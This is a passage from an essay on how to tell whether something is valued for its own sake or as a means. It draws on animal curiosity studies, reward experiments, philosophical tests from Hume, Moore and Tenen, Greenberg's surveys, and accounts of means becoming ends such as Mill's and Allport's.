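- Monkeys held a spring-loaded door open for several hours a day, day after day, if they had something lively to watch.
- In a box with two levers, monkeys preferred the one that let them hear 12 seconds of sound from the rest of their colony. When the experimenters swapped the levers, the monkeys switched too.
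- Infant monkeys only two or three months old learned simple problems when the reward was a chance to handle objects.
- Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar area that contained no food and no mate.

One experiment gave monkeys something close to television: a choice of two films with identical content. They looked at both about equally often, but watched for longer when the film was in focus, bright, in colour, the right way up and running at normal speed.

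The first possibility is that animals explore for the sake of food, since looking around makes them more likely to find some. Hungry animals probably do explore more, though *Stimulation Drives* describes the results for rats as markedly inconsistent. But the monkeys did not seem to be looking for food in particular. In an experiment that Butler and Harry Harlow published in 1954, a toy train was a strong incentive to look and a bowl of fruit a weaker one, according to a caption in Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*.

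Boredom is harder to rule out. Experimenters kept monkeys in an empty, lighted box for two, four or eight hours before letting them look out, and the longer the monkeys had been inside, the more often they opened the door. Monkeys in a dark box will press a lever just for a flash of light. The encyclopedia article therefore favours a general drive for stimulation and change over curiosity about the world. A clear film also provides more stimulation than a blurred one, so even the preference for a film in focus fits both explanations.

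Humphrey (1972), who also studied what rhesus monkeys like to look at, pointed out that an animal's or a person's preference for one sight over another does not by itself show the reason for it. A monkey might watch because it is interested in what is happening, or because the sight is pleasant. It cannot tell us which, and it would open the door just as often in either case. So these experiments show that monkeys look without a food reward, but not what they get from looking.

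Monkeys also look more after hours in a bare box, but this doesn't show that looking is a means to something else. They want food more after a day without it, too. A drive that grows with deprivation explains when an animal wants something, but doesn't settle whether the animal wants it for itself.

### Rewarding children for drawing

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett did the reverse in 1973 by adding a reward to something children already liked. They chose 51 nursery-school children, according to Structural Learning's *Overjustification Effect*, who drew with felt-tip pens in their free time. The researchers told some beforehand that they would get a certificate for drawing. Others received the same certificate as a surprise, and a third group got nothing. When the pens reappeared in the classroom a week or two later, with no certificate on offer, the children who had drawn for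 a promised certificate spent about half as much time drawing as the others.

The children with the surprise certificate went on drawing as much as those without one, so the certificate itself did not cause the drop in drawing. The researchers proposed that a child who draws for a promised reward may come to see drawing as something he does for rewards, and then has less reason to draw when nobody offers him one. This is known as the *overjustification effect*. If they are right, the children had not been drawing for the sake of anything like a certificate before the experiment. But a child may also feel that an adult has taken over his game, or conclude that drawing must be a chore if grown-ups reward it. Either could put him off drawing without changing what he wanted from it.

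Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) combined the results of 128 experiments on rewards. They measured how long people kept at a task when they were free to stop and no longer expected a reward. Their effect sizes are in standard deviations, so that −0.40 means an average drop of four tenths of the usual spread between people:

- rewards for taking part: −0.40
- rewards for finishing: −0.36
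- rewards for doing well: −0.28
- praise and other positive feedback: +0.33

People's reported interest fell much less, by 0.15 after rewards for taking part and 0.17 after rewards for finishing. So some people may have spent less time on a task while finding it nearly as interesting as before.

In a 1994 meta-analysis, Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a milder conclusion, that rewards generally do little harm except when people expect a prize simply for doing a task, however well they do it. Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied that this analysis was seriously flawed, partly because it included dull tasks, in which people had no interest for rewards to reduce. Cameron and Pierce, writing with Robert Eisenberger, answered that rewards for reaching a definite standard can increase interest. The dispute was partly about whether schools should give prizes, but both sides agreed that expecting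 a prize just for taking part can make people less willing to continue an interesting task. Structural Learning also describes this effect as conditional.

Psychologists call a child "intrinsically motivated" if he keeps drawing when the experimenter offers him no reward. This measure doesn't show that he is drawing for its own sake, because it rules out only the experimenter's reward. He may still hope that his teacher will admire the picture, or he may be bored and prefer the pens to the alternatives. He may also like the feeling of getting better at drawing, which would explain why praise made people carry on for longer.

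Some of these payoffs are less likely for the viewer. She is watching alone, so nobody will admire her for it, and nobody gets much better at watching a detective series. Rieger and Bente report that films and videos do much less than games to give people a sense of mastery or control. She may still be watching to relieve boredom or to meet a need for stimulation like the monkeys'. Both explanations are less likely on evenings when she has plenty of other things she would like to do and watches the series anyway. She will presumably still get pleasure from it, and no experimenter can remove that pleasure without changing her enjoyment.

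## Tests for telling terminal from instrumental values

The viewer can try in imagination to separate things that no experimenter can separate in life. Philosophers have mostly worked this way. They ask her a question, or tell her to picture the evening with something missing, and draw a conclusion from what she says she would want. These tests rely on her knowing her own mind, and each of them can go wrong even if she does. (An observer could try instead to infer her goals from her behaviour, which has problems of its own.)

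### Asking why until the answers stop

The simplest test is to keep asking why. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry* (1751), Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful. He can give no reason for hating pain, so Hume calls this an ultimate end. The man might also say that he wants health so that he can work, and that he works for money, which is "the instrument of pleasure". Hume thinks it absurd to ask for a reason beyond that, since the reasons cannot go on forever.

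So one want can lead to two ends, and a questioner who follows only one chain of reasons will miss the other. The viewer may also have two reasons for watching the series. She may say that it helps her relax and sleep, which is good for her health. She may also say that she wants to know who the murderer is, and have nothing to add when her colleague asks why. She can watch the series as a means to health and also want to follow the story for its own sake, so her colleague has to ask at each step whether she has any other reason.

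The questioner also has to avoid pressing too hard. *Your intrinsic values* (2023), an article on Clearer Thinking, the website Spencer Greenberg founded, describes a violinist called Jordan who is asked why playing matters. Jordan says that playing is a way to express emotions, which leads to catharsis and a deeper connection with oneself, and that these bring happiness and inner peace. The questions end there because Jordan values happiness and inner peace for their own sake. But Jordan was asked for a further reason each time, and an obliging person can nearly always find one. Nobody asked whether Jordan would still want to play the violin if it brought no more inner peace than gardening does.

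The philosopher William Frankena listed many things that might be good in themselves, including life, consciousness and aesthetic experience. *Rock bottom terminal value*, a forum post, argues that even life and consciousness are only instrumental, because the writer wants them in order to be happy and would not want them if existence were nothing but misery. This confuses a condition for wanting something with the purpose of wanting it, as does the argument that the viewer wants only pleasure because she would stop watching without it.

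The post also claims that the mother who dies to save her son acts for the sake of happiness, because she judges the world in which he lives to be "more flourishing". But then "happiness" means whatever outcome a person thinks best, so every chain of whys will end in happiness, and we learn nothing about what the mother wanted.

It is also unclear how to recognise the end of a chain of reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone says it is good to help people in need because it is good that their needs be satisfied. Asked why *that* is good, he may say that it just is, or he may say that it gives people pleasure, which can be questioned in turn. Greenberg suggests that a person who values autonomy for its own sake will find it very hard to say why. But people also run out of answers because they have forgotten their reasons or never thought about them. For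 example, a man may always watch the ten o'clock news to put off going to bed without knowing that this is why he does it.

### Imagining a thing on its own

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, G. E. Moore's test is to imagine that a thing exists "in absolute isolation", with nothing else in the universe, and to ask whether its existence would be good. Money fails this test because there would be nothing to buy.

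The test is about what is good, but the viewer can use it to find out what she values by asking whether she would care if the thing existed. Suppose the universe contained only fifty minutes of someone enjoying a detective story. Many people would think that better than no universe, so the enjoyment seems to pass the test. A recording of the series in empty space probably fails, for the reason Yudkowsky gave about his unwatched screensaver.

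A universe containing only a viewer's fifty minutes of enjoyment is harder to imagine than it seems. She enjoys episode nine because she has seen the other eight, and in this universe nobody has seen anything before. She could have false memories of the earlier episodes, but then her case is rather different from that of a real viewer who watched them. Moore's test works worst for things that people value for their history. A dress alone in the universe never belonged to Princess Diana, so anyone who applies the test to it is no longer thinking about the dress that admirers want.

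Isolation can also mislead about the parts of an enjoyment. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Attention that is worth nothing by itself may therefore make an enjoyment much better than the same amount of pleasure alone, as salt improves soup but is unpleasant by itself. So although attention without pleasure was worth little to the reviewer of the feeble comedy, it does not follow that all the value of the viewer's enjoyment comes from pleasure.

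Roderick Chisholm tried to turn the isolation test into a definition. On his first version, roughly, a state of affairs is intrinsically good if its goodness could be all the goodness there is in the world. After Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee showed in 1981 that the details did not work, he proposed that we consider a state of affairs as such, leaving out its circumstances and consequences, and ask what attitude it would be fitting to take towards it. This version is easier to apply to the viewer, since we can think about her delight in a story without imagining a universe that contains nothing else. But we still have to decide what belongs to the state and what is only a circumstance, and her having seen the first eight episodes could be either.

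Moore also compared whole worlds, and thought it absurd to prefer one that contained only pleasure to one that had slightly less pleasure but also had knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. Greenberg put a similar choice to an audience. In world A, each person has 30 units of happiness because a machine convinces everyone, every second, that they are winning the Nobel Prize. In world B, each person has 29.9 units, lives in a pleasant place and has fairly accurate beliefs. A number of people in the audience denied that A was better.

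Anyone who prefers B gives up only a third of one per cent of the happiness for something else, so the test will detect even a weak concern for truth. But Weijers and Nicholls's objection to comparing equally pleasant lives applies almost as strongly here, because a hedonist who is slightly unsure of hedonism might well give up 0.1 units to be safe. If the viewer would give up a tiny amount of pleasure to see the real series rather than merely feel content, she may want the series, or she may just be hedging.

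### Taking away the effects

Greenberg recommends imagining that a thing no longer has its effects, with everything else unchanged, and asking whether we would still value it. In his example, inflation is so severe that money buys nothing. Most people would then see their banknotes as paper, so they had valued money only for its effects. But if a woman greatly enjoys an experience and a friend objects that she took home no party favours, the friend has missed the point, because the woman wanted the experience itself.

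A viewer can list what watching a series might do for her and cross off the benefits she won't get. Perhaps the next episode will leave her no more rested tomorrow than staring at a wall would, it will teach her nothing, and she will have no one to discuss it with because nobody at the office has seen it. If she still wants to watch, she seems to want it for its own sake.

She has to cross the effects off in the right way, though. In the decision model, rest was worth 1 to her and the story 0.5, and her chance of being rested was 0.7 after the series and 0.9 after a walk. Here are two ways of removing rest as a reason for watching:

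| | Series | Walk | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is more restful than the other (0.7 each) | 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 | 0.7 | Series |
| The series is no longer restful, but the walk still is | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.9 | Walk |

In the first row, the series is ahead by 0.5, which is what the story is worth to her. In the second, the story is still worth 0.5 to her, but she goes for a walk. So when her colleague asks, "Would you still watch it if it didn't relax you?", she could truthfully say no even if the story is a terminal value for her. He should ask whether she would still prefer the series to something *equally* relaxing.

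Greenberg also warns that people can overlook one of their reasons for wanting something. For example, a man wonders whether he values a huge pile of gold coins for its own sake. He imagines that he can't use it to buy a pirate ship or make himself king, and finds that he still wants it. But he has assumed without noticing that he could melt it down into a statue of himself, and he wants the gold for the statue.

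Suppose a viewer wants to watch an episode, then imagines that she will forget it by morning. If she no longer wants to watch it, she had probably been counting on remembering it, perhaps to follow the rest of the season. The episode may still be more than a means, since it may be part of something longer that she wants to enjoy, as a chapter is part of a novel.

She can also remove too much. If she crosses off pleasure as one more effect of the episode, she has to imagine following the plot without enjoying it, like the bored reviewer. Losing interest at that point would not show that she wanted only the pleasure, because she has removed part of what she was asking about.

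### Changing the belief behind the want

Instrumental values depend on beliefs about what leads to what, as the penicillin example showed. So another test is to change the belief and see whether the person still wants the thing. Suppose the viewer's series is Danish, and she says she watches it to improve her Danish. Then a teacher convinces her that she learns almost nothing while reading the subtitles. If she gives up the series for an evening class, she was probably watching to learn, but if she keeps watching, she had some other reason.

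One advantage of this test is that it can use real cases, since people do find out that things are useless. But it rules out only the purpose that depended on the belief. The viewer who doesn't care about Danish may still be watching to relax.

People can also keep wanting something after their reason for wanting it has gone. Greenberg describes someone who values autonomy highly and takes a well-paid job in finance because he associates a lack of money with a lack of autonomy. He works extremely hard for thirty years and then realises that the job has taken away his autonomy. For much of that time he kept going out of inertia. If the viewer watches her Danish series for another fortnight after talking to the teacher, she may also be acting out of inertia.

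Testing whether a want depends on a belief can also misclassify a terminal value as instrumental. A man loves a film about a mountain rescue but loses interest when he learns that the writers made the story up. His wish to watch depended on a belief, but he was not using the film to bring anything about. He enjoyed following what he took to be real events, and that was what he wanted. A want can depend on a belief about what a thing is, as well as on a belief about what it will do.

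### Offering a better means

If someone wants a thing only as a means, they should be willing to swap it for something that serves the end better. Greenberg gives the example of a person with a long plan to become a tenured professor, who has not realised that the job attracts him as a way to understand the world more deeply. He might get most of that understanding by studying in his free time, with much less effort. If he drops the plan with relief when he sees this, he wanted the professorship as a means.

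The viewer says she watches to relax, so her colleague suggests a hot bath, which relaxes her more. If she is delighted with the idea and forgets about the series, she was watching to relax. If she says she would miss the episode, she also had another reason to watch.

Whether she feels she has given something up is more informative than which one she chooses. After a dreadful week, she may take the bath only because she wants rest more than the story that night. A better experiment is to give her the bath first. If she is fully rested afterward and still wants to see the episode, she wants something from it besides rest.

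A refusal can mislead as well. She may not believe that the bath will work, or she may just prefer her usual routine, like the people whom De Brigard suspected of status quo bias. And sometimes nothing else serves the end. A parent with one particular recording that gets the baby to sleep will not exchange it for anything, and may be heartily sick of it. (Offering to remove the taste itself with a pill is a separate test.)

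### Marks of valuing something for its own sake

All these tests rely on some idea of what valuing a thing for its own sake is like. In *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, Tenen (2022) looks for a feature that always distinguishes it from valuing a thing for the sake of something else, without assuming in advance what people can value for its own sake. He counts it against a proposed feature if it rules out a view that some philosophers seriously hold.

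People can value something for its own sake without thinking that it has interests they could act for, as a friend does. For example, they value pleasures for their own sakes, though a pleasure has no interests.

A more promising idea is that valuing something for its own sake is unconditional and does not come from valuing anything else. Family heirlooms are a problem for this idea. A man cherishes his grandmother's clock on the condition that it was hers, and his love of the clock comes from his love of her. Yet several philosophers think he values it partly for its own sake, because he doesn't treat it as he would a digital photograph that reminded him of her equally well. Tucker would call this sentimental value and would not be persuaded by the example. Tenen claims only that a definition should not settle whether Tucker is right.

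Perhaps the relevant condition is usefulness, so that people value a thing on the condition that it is useful when they value it for the sake of something else, but not when they value it for its own sake. Tenen responds with the example of a cyclist who wants a racing bicycle for winning races but might also admire the sleek, aerodynamic design that makes it so fast. She would stop admiring the design if she found that it didn't work. Her admiration therefore depends on a belief about how the bicycle functions, even though she doesn't admire the design as a way to win anything. The example is also a problem for the test of changing the belief, which would class her admiration as instrumental.

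Gerald Gaus proposed that a person values something for its own sake if and only if she is disposed to feel a positive emotion towards it. Tenen gives the example of a man whose car breaks down again just after coming back from the garage. He has another car at home, so he can still get to work, but he scowls at this one and slams the bonnet. He values the car only for transport, yet his emotion is directed at the car itself and not just at the loss of a ride.

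Gaus could answer that a scowl is hardly a positive emotion. A better example might be a driver who feels a rush of affection for an old van when it starts on a freezing morning, but would replace it tomorrow with something more reliable. Tenen also considers whether emotions such as grief, pride or adoration occur only when people value things for their own sakes. Some of them may, but people do not usually grieve when a pleasure ends, so the absence of grief doesn't show that someone valued a thing only as a means. The viewer may be sad when her series finishes for good, but not at the end of every enjoyable evening.

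The last mark is irreplaceability, which is what the offer of a better means relies on. Guy Fletcher used it to defend the value of heirlooms. He pointed out that people can reasonably refuse to exchange an heirloom even for something that would give them the same pleasure, comfort and memories. Tenen thinks that this reasoning can go wrong in both directions:

- Someone enjoys a song on the radio and seems to value hearing it for its own sake. But if the station played it again a few minutes later, that would do just as well, so what she values is replaceable.
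- Candace loses a ring while moving house. It came to her partner from the partner's grandmother, and Candace cares about it only because her partner gets a special joy from holding it. No other ring will do, so for her it is irreplaceable, but she does not value it for its own sake.

The ring is the more damaging example because people often define their ends so narrowly that only one thing can serve them. The viewer may insist on one particular series because she loves it, or because it is the only one her daughter will watch with her.

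### Tenen's account

Tenen concludes that the difference does not lie in how people treat a thing. They may seek out, protect or share something whether they value it for its own sake or as a means, so he looks at why they take themselves to have reasons to do these things. On his account, a person values something *for the sake of something else* if she is prone to do both of the following:

1. She wants the thing to contribute to something other than itself.
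2. She treats that desire as a reason to respond to the thing in the ways that go with valuing it, such as getting it, looking after it, or being sorry when it breaks.

A thing can contribute to another by helping to cause it or by being part of it, as sugar is part of a cake. Someone values a thing *for its own sake* if she is prone to treat at least some considerations other than its contribution to something else as reasons to respond to it in the ways valuing involves. A cyclist who looks after her bicycle partly because she wants to win and partly because it is a fine piece of engineering values it both instrumentally and for its own sake.

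Tenen uses two cases to show that the desire and the reason are both necessary for valuing one thing for the sake of another. A window shopper would love to own a very expensive coat, but she looks at it for fun and does not take her longing as a reason to buy it, so she does not value the coat for the sake of wearing it. A student judges that he ought to spend the evening in the library preparing for an exam, but he has no desire to and is going to a party. Tenen thinks that he does not value the library for the sake of the exam, though he may wish he did.

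In a third, more awkward case, someone has to put down a sick pet and picks up the syringe. She seems not to want to use it, so on this account she would not value it even as an instrument, which is hard to believe. Tenen replies that it depends on the description. She does not want to kill her pet, but she wants to end its misery with as little pain as possible, and she wants to use the syringe for that. This is plausible, but the same reply could defend the account against almost any counterexample, including the student, who surely wants to pass the exam and under that description might want the library too.

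The account includes "prone to" because people seldom think about most of what they use. The viewer has never considered the wiring in her refrigerator, but she plans to keep using the refrigerator and would want to repair the wires if they failed, so Tenen counts her as valuing them now. To find out what she values as a means, we have to take as given what she values for its own sake and some of her plans. The account is therefore of limited use as a test, because we often don't know what she values for its own sake.

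Tenen's account helps interpret the answers when we keep asking why someone values something. He tentatively suggests that a person can value one thing for the sake of a second, and the second for the sake of a third, without valuing the first for the sake of the third. The viewer may watch a series to relax, and want to relax so that she will sleep, without ever wanting the series to help her sleep. Tenen also allows for loops, as when a farmer values himself partly for the sake of tending his fields, and values tending them because it feeds him. The viewer may likewise value her work for the sake of her evenings, and her evenings for the sake of her work. It might be irrational for such a loop never to lead to anything she wanted for itself, but Tenen allows for it because he is describing how people actually value things.

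A journal referee raised a worry about love. A man who loves a woman wants to spend time with her, so he wants her to be part of a state of affairs in which they are together. If all his reasons for seeking her out involve such desires, then on Tenen's account he values her only for the sake of something else. Tenen answers that a lover must have some reasons that do not rest on these desires, and that "because she is who she is" can be one. He adds that we can ask the man why he wants to spend time with her. If the man can say only that it makes him happy or does the world some good, he does not value her for her own sake.

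The same worry arises for the viewer, because she wants the series as part of an enjoyable evening. On this account she values it for the sake of the evening, as one values sugar for the sake of the cake. Tenen's follow-up question separates two kinds of viewer. One wants to spend the evening with this series because its dialogue is sharp, and she values the series partly for its own sake. The other wants to watch it because it puts her in a good mood, and she would be happy with any series that did the same. Either viewer's enjoyment can be a terminal value. Tenen says that someone who likes the pleasure of drinking coffee presumably seeks it just for the pleasurable experience, and not only to improve his general mood.

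Tenen's account still has two weaknesses. It describes valuing something for its own sake only negatively, by saying what the reasons for such valuing do not always rest on. Tenen also assumes that there is no third kind of valuing, which he admits is controversial. The woman who watches an old comedy every Christmas because her father loved it does not want the film to contribute to anything, so Tenen would have to say that if she values it, she values it for its own sake. Langton, who discussed a similar case about a wedding ring, would say that she values it for her father's sake.

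The other weakness of Tenen's account is that it is hard to apply, because it requires knowing what a person treats as a reason, and people can be wrong about that. A man who believes he watches television to avoid burning out will say he wants his viewing to help his work. Tenen's account explains what would make his belief true, but not how he could check it.

### Asking people what they value

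Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018) describes how Greenberg asked people directly about their values. Participants read a short introduction to intrinsic values, in Greenberg's sense, and then sorted 60 candidates into three categories: things they did not value, things they valued but not intrinsically, and things they would value even if they got no other benefit from them.

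He recruited people through Facebook and Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. To stay in the results, participants had to answer at least two of three quiz questions correctly and give an acceptable definition of intrinsic value. This removed about 30 per cent of the data and left 215 people. Of these, 81 fully identified as effective altruists, 66 partly did, and 68 did not.

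The item "I myself feel happy" was an intrinsic value for 77 per cent of the 215. Greenberg also gives figures for his American sample:

- people I know feel happy: 69 per cent
- others love me: 63 per cent
- people trust me: 62 per cent
- humans are kind to each other: 60 per cent
- humans have the freedom to pursue what they choose: 57 per cent
- people I know suffer less: 50 per cent
- people suffer less: 49 per cent
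- people I know get what they want: 44 per cent

Among the effective altruists, 44 per cent selected believing true things, 42 per cent selected continuing to learn, and 36 per cent selected people's freedom to pursue what they choose. Many people in the group therefore claimed several terminal values, despite its reputation for caring about one thing.

The published items do not include watching films or listening to music. The closest are having more pleasure than usual, experiencing a wide variety of things, and beautiful things continuing to exist. Clearer Thinking reports only which groups these were associated with. For instance, people who did not identify as effective altruists were more likely to value the continued existence of beautiful things, after controlling for age, gender and politics.

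Greenberg tells his audience to take the results "with a large grain of salt", and Clearer Thinking expects people's ratings to correlate with their real intrinsic values but does not consider them a definitive measure. Some of the figures suggest that this caution is justified. Only about half of the American sample said that they valued other people suffering less for its own sake, though it is hard to see what further purpose it would serve for the other half. Being trusted is useful in many ways, yet 62 per cent said that they would value it even if it brought them nothing else. That may be true, or they may have forgotten to remove one of the benefits, like the man with the gold coins.

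The screening also removed nearly a third of the data, which came from people who had trouble with the concept even after an introduction. The proportion was higher among those who were not effective altruists, and the people who remained were probably more used to thinking in these terms than the public is. Clearer Thinking later built a longer-running test from this research, which 2,106 people had finished by 2023, but a larger sample would not correct for a mistake that most participants make.

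### Liking a thing and valuing it

Greenberg also warns against mistaking a pleasant feeling for a terminal value. Someone may love watching kittens play with yarn, but he probably doesn't want to fill the universe with them. He may value the pleasure he gets from watching, or the kittens' own enjoyment, for its own sake, and can easily confuse this with valuing the scene itself.

A person can like something without wanting it. A viewer might feel a warm glow whenever she hears the theme tune of a programme from her childhood, yet have no wish to hear it again or to see the programme. Confusing liking with wanting matters for every test in which she imagines something and consults her reaction, because imagining it can feel pleasant whether or not she wants it.

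But filling the universe is a poor test of whether someone values a thing or only likes it. The viewer doesn't want the universe full of detective series either, and may not even want a second episode tonight, but she can still want the first one for its own sake. Greenberg himself says that people can satisfy some of their values and never satisfy others. His test may suit values about the whole world, such as an end to suffering, where more is always better. For an evening's entertainment, it makes more sense to ask whether she would take some trouble to see the episode, with the effects held equal, or would merely smile if it happened to be on.

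Greenberg recommends running any test more than once, since a person's answer may depend on what he had for breakfast. He also thinks that reflection changes people's values, and that a thought experiment can do so by exposing an inconsistency. If he is right, the viewer cannot assume that the tests only reveal values she already had, because answering questions about her evening may slightly change what she wants from it.

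| Test | Verdict on the evening with the series | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ask why until the answers stop | Forks: one chain ends in health, another in following the story | People invent reasons, forget reasons, or mistake a condition for a purpose |
| Imagine the thing alone | The enjoyment passes, but an unwatched recording probably fails | Removes a thing's history; undervalues parts that matter only within a whole |
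| Take away the effects | Terminal, if she prefers it to something equally restful | Leaves an effect in by accident, or removes the pleasure that is part of the enjoyment |
| Change the supporting belief | Not just for learning Danish, if she carries on | Habits persist; enjoyment can depend on beliefs too |
| Offer a better means | Not just for rest, if she still wants the episode after a bath | A stronger end can outweigh a terminal value; some means have no substitute |
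| Look for unconditional, underived valuing | Unclear, since her wish to watch has many conditions | Rules out heirlooms and the racing bicycle |
| Look for emotion | Terminal, if she is fond of the series | People have feelings about mere tools |
| Look for irreplaceability | Terminal, if no other series will do | Misses the replayed song; wrongly includes the lost ring |
| Ask what her reasons rest on (Tenen) | Terminal, if some of them do not rest on wanting it to contribute to anything else | No third kind of valuing; relies on her knowing her reasons |
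| Ask her to rate it (Greenberg) | Terminal, if she says she would value it with no other benefit | Many people misunderstand the question; liking can pass for valuing |

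## How means become ends, and whether the distinction is sharp

The viewer who passes these tests now might have failed them a year ago. She may have started the series because everyone at the office was talking about it, and found by the fourth episode that she wanted to watch it even if nobody mentioned it again. The change can also be slower. A young lawyer buys an opera subscription so that the senior partner at his firm, who never misses a first night, will see him there. At first he just waits for the interval. Three years later the partner retires to Portugal, and the lawyer renews his subscription because he has come to love opera.

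Suppose, with invented numbers, that impressing the partner is worth 1 to the lawyer, that an evening at the opera has a 0.6 chance of doing so, and that a quiet evening at home is worth 0.3.

| | Opera | Home | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner attends, and opera bores him | 0.6 | 0.3 | Opera |
| The partner has gone, and opera still bores him | 0 | 0.3 | Home |
| The partner has gone, and he enjoys opera at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Opera |

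Only his chance of impressing the partner changes between the first two rows. In the third, he gets something from opera that he did not get before. The decision model cannot explain how that happened, because it takes his utility function as given.

Perhaps he always valued enjoying music at 0.5 and had to learn how to listen to opera. In that case he has found a new way to get something he already wanted, and no means has become an end. This explanation is plausible for many acquired tastes, but it seems implausible for the miser, who did not want coins for their own sake when he was young.

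### Mill on money and music

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that people desire nothing for its own sake except happiness, so he had to explain why some people, such as misers, seem to desire money or virtue for itself. He explained this by association. People who constantly use money to get pleasant things come to find the money itself pleasant, and many then want to have it more than they want to spend it. Mill thought that people come to love virtue in the same way, though he considered that a much better result.

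Mill tried to save his theory by saying that when someone comes to desire money for itself, it becomes *part* of that person's happiness. He also gave music as an example. Enjoying a concert is part of a music lover's happiness, not a means to something separate from it.

G. E. Moore ridiculed this in *Principia Ethica* (1903), asking whether Mill seriously believed that actual coins could be part of a pleasant feeling. This is a fair objection to what Mill says about money, because the miser's coins are separate from the pleasure he takes in them. The objection is weaker against what Mill says about music. Hearing an aria is part of enjoying it, so the lawyer's new end fits Mill's theory better than the miser's does.

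Mill also noticed that people go on doing things out of habit after they have stopped wanting them. Someone who once went to the opera for its own sake might, after thirty years as a subscriber, still go every month without looking forward to it or enjoying it much. Repetition can therefore produce either a new end or a routine, and an observer cannot tell which just by counting the visits.

### Motives that outlive their origins

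In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport turned Mill's observation into a general principle of personality. He was arguing against Freud and William McDougall, who both traced adult interests back to a few instincts. On their view, a concert artist's devotion to music might really be self-assertion or a disguised sexual drive. Allport accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but denied that they still depend on them. He compared them to a tree, which grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. He called a motive *functionally autonomous* when it continues without support from the motive it came from.

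Most of his evidence comes from ordinary life. A sailor goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea. A musician first practises hard because someone sneered at his playing, and he loves his instrument more than anything else long after anyone would dare to sneer. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life.

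Allport also cites an experiment in which rats that had learned a habit only because they were hungry often kept performing it when full. In another, an experimenter put collodion, an irritating film, on rats' ears, which made them scratch and clean themselves. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making many more cleaning movements than untreated rats.

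These rats show that behaviour can outlast its cause, but nobody would say the rats had come to value cleaning their ears for its own sake. Allport applies the same principle to tics, phobias, a drunkard's cravings and a love of music. All of them are independent of their origins, so functional autonomy is not enough to make something a terminal value. Even the sailor is a doubtful case, because he may want the sea for itself, or he may want to feel twenty-five again and think the sea would help.

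Allport took McDougall's objection more seriously. If a means turns into a motive through use, people should become more and more eager to do whatever they have practised most. But adults have practised walking, talking and dressing for decades, and they mostly do these things for the sake of something else. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while it is incomplete. A child learning to dress and a new driver both practise the skill for its own sake, and lose interest once it is automatic. He thought interests such as art, science and love last because people never finish with them.

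This account fits the lawyer quite well. There is always another opera he doesn't know, and he hears more in the ones he does. It also fits a detective series, whose viewer may well lose interest once the murderer is named at the end. But it does not explain why people put on a record they have known by heart since they were sixteen. They have nothing left to complete, and they may love it more than anything they have heard since. Allport concedes in a footnote that some people go on enjoying walks or talking for their own sake, and he would have to make many more such exceptions for music.

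### When a means fuses with its end

Allport reports that industrial workers who were offered a bonus for faster work kept up the faster pace after their employers withdrew it. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment on children's drawing, in which nursery-school children who drew for a promised certificate drew less once nobody was offering one. A theory of how means become ends should explain when a reward will strengthen an interest and when it will weaken it.

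Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose that people experience an activity as its own end when they mentally fuse it with a goal. They call this *means-ends fusion*, and they treat it as a matter of degree. Four conditions promote it:

- *Repeated pairing*: the activity and the goal often occur together.
- *Uniqueness*: the activity is connected with this goal and no other, or the goal with this activity.
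- *Similarity*: the activity and the goal seem alike.
- *Immediacy*: the goal arrives during the activity or soon after it.

The lawyer's first season meets several of these conditions. He goes every month, the partner greets him each time, and the greeting comes in the first interval. If he were hoping only for a promotion at the end of the year, the theory predicts that the opera would feel more like work.

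In *It's About Time* (2018), Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach, two of the psychologists behind the fusion theory, asked people to find the differences between pairs of pictures. Some expected a bonus as soon as they finished, while others expected the same bonus a month later. Afterwards, when no further bonus was on offer, more of those who had expected immediate payment chose to carry on with the task. This is surprising, since one might expect prompt payment to distract people more from the pictures. On the fusion theory, the prompt payment made the task itself feel rewarding. Its proponents can also say that a certificate has little in common with drawing and arrives only when the drawing is over, but it would be easy to find such an explanation after the fact for almost any result.

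The experiment shows that the timing of a reward can affect whether people keep looking for differences between pictures. But the people who continued may simply have been in a better mood, so the experiment does not show that they had come to value the task for its own sake.

In this theory, "its own end" also seems to mean something different from what philosophers mean by it. According to Kruglanski and colleagues, when an activity fuses with a goal, it takes on the feeling that belongs to the goal. If the lawyer's goal was the partner's approval, opera should come to give him the feeling of being approved of. He might sit through *Tosca* feeling important, and think that he loves it, without caring what happens to Tosca. We would not usually say that he had come to love opera unless, at some point in those three years, he had also started listening to it.

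*The Structure of Intrinsic Motivation*, a later review, contrasts this approach with theories in which certain contents motivate people regardless of their relation to a goal. Explaining the lawyer's case probably requires both. Regular rewards can keep him in his seat, but they could hardly have made him love three hours of a dentist's drill. Woolley and Fishbach (2023), in *The Means–Ends Fusion Model of Intrinsic Motivation*, describe similarity as a perceived fit between means and end, so the activity's content has some role in their model too.

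### Having an end for a reason

So far the lawyer has come to love opera by accident. Suppose instead that he does so deliberately. He notices that the partner can always tell when someone is pretending to love opera, and concludes that the surest way to impress him is to love it sincerely. He takes a course, listens to one act every night and, after a year, succeeds. He now has a terminal value that he acquired as a means to promotion.

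A person can have an instrumental reason to acquire a terminal value, which is something he wants for its own sake. Schmidtz (2008) explains in *Choosing Ends* that the reason for *choosing* an end may differ from the reason for *pursuing* it. The lawyer chose to acquire a love of opera because it would help his career. When he goes to hear *Tosca* on a free evening, he goes because he loves it, and he may not think about his career.

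David Schmidtz gives the example of Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to settle on something. She decides to become a surgeon. Schmidtz calls her goal of having a career a *maieutic* end, from the Greek word for midwifery, meaning an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. Once Kate has settled on surgery, she has achieved this goal and can stop pursuing it, though she still values having a career. He compares this with a car parked on a hill, which its owner values all along but has to chase only if the brake fails.

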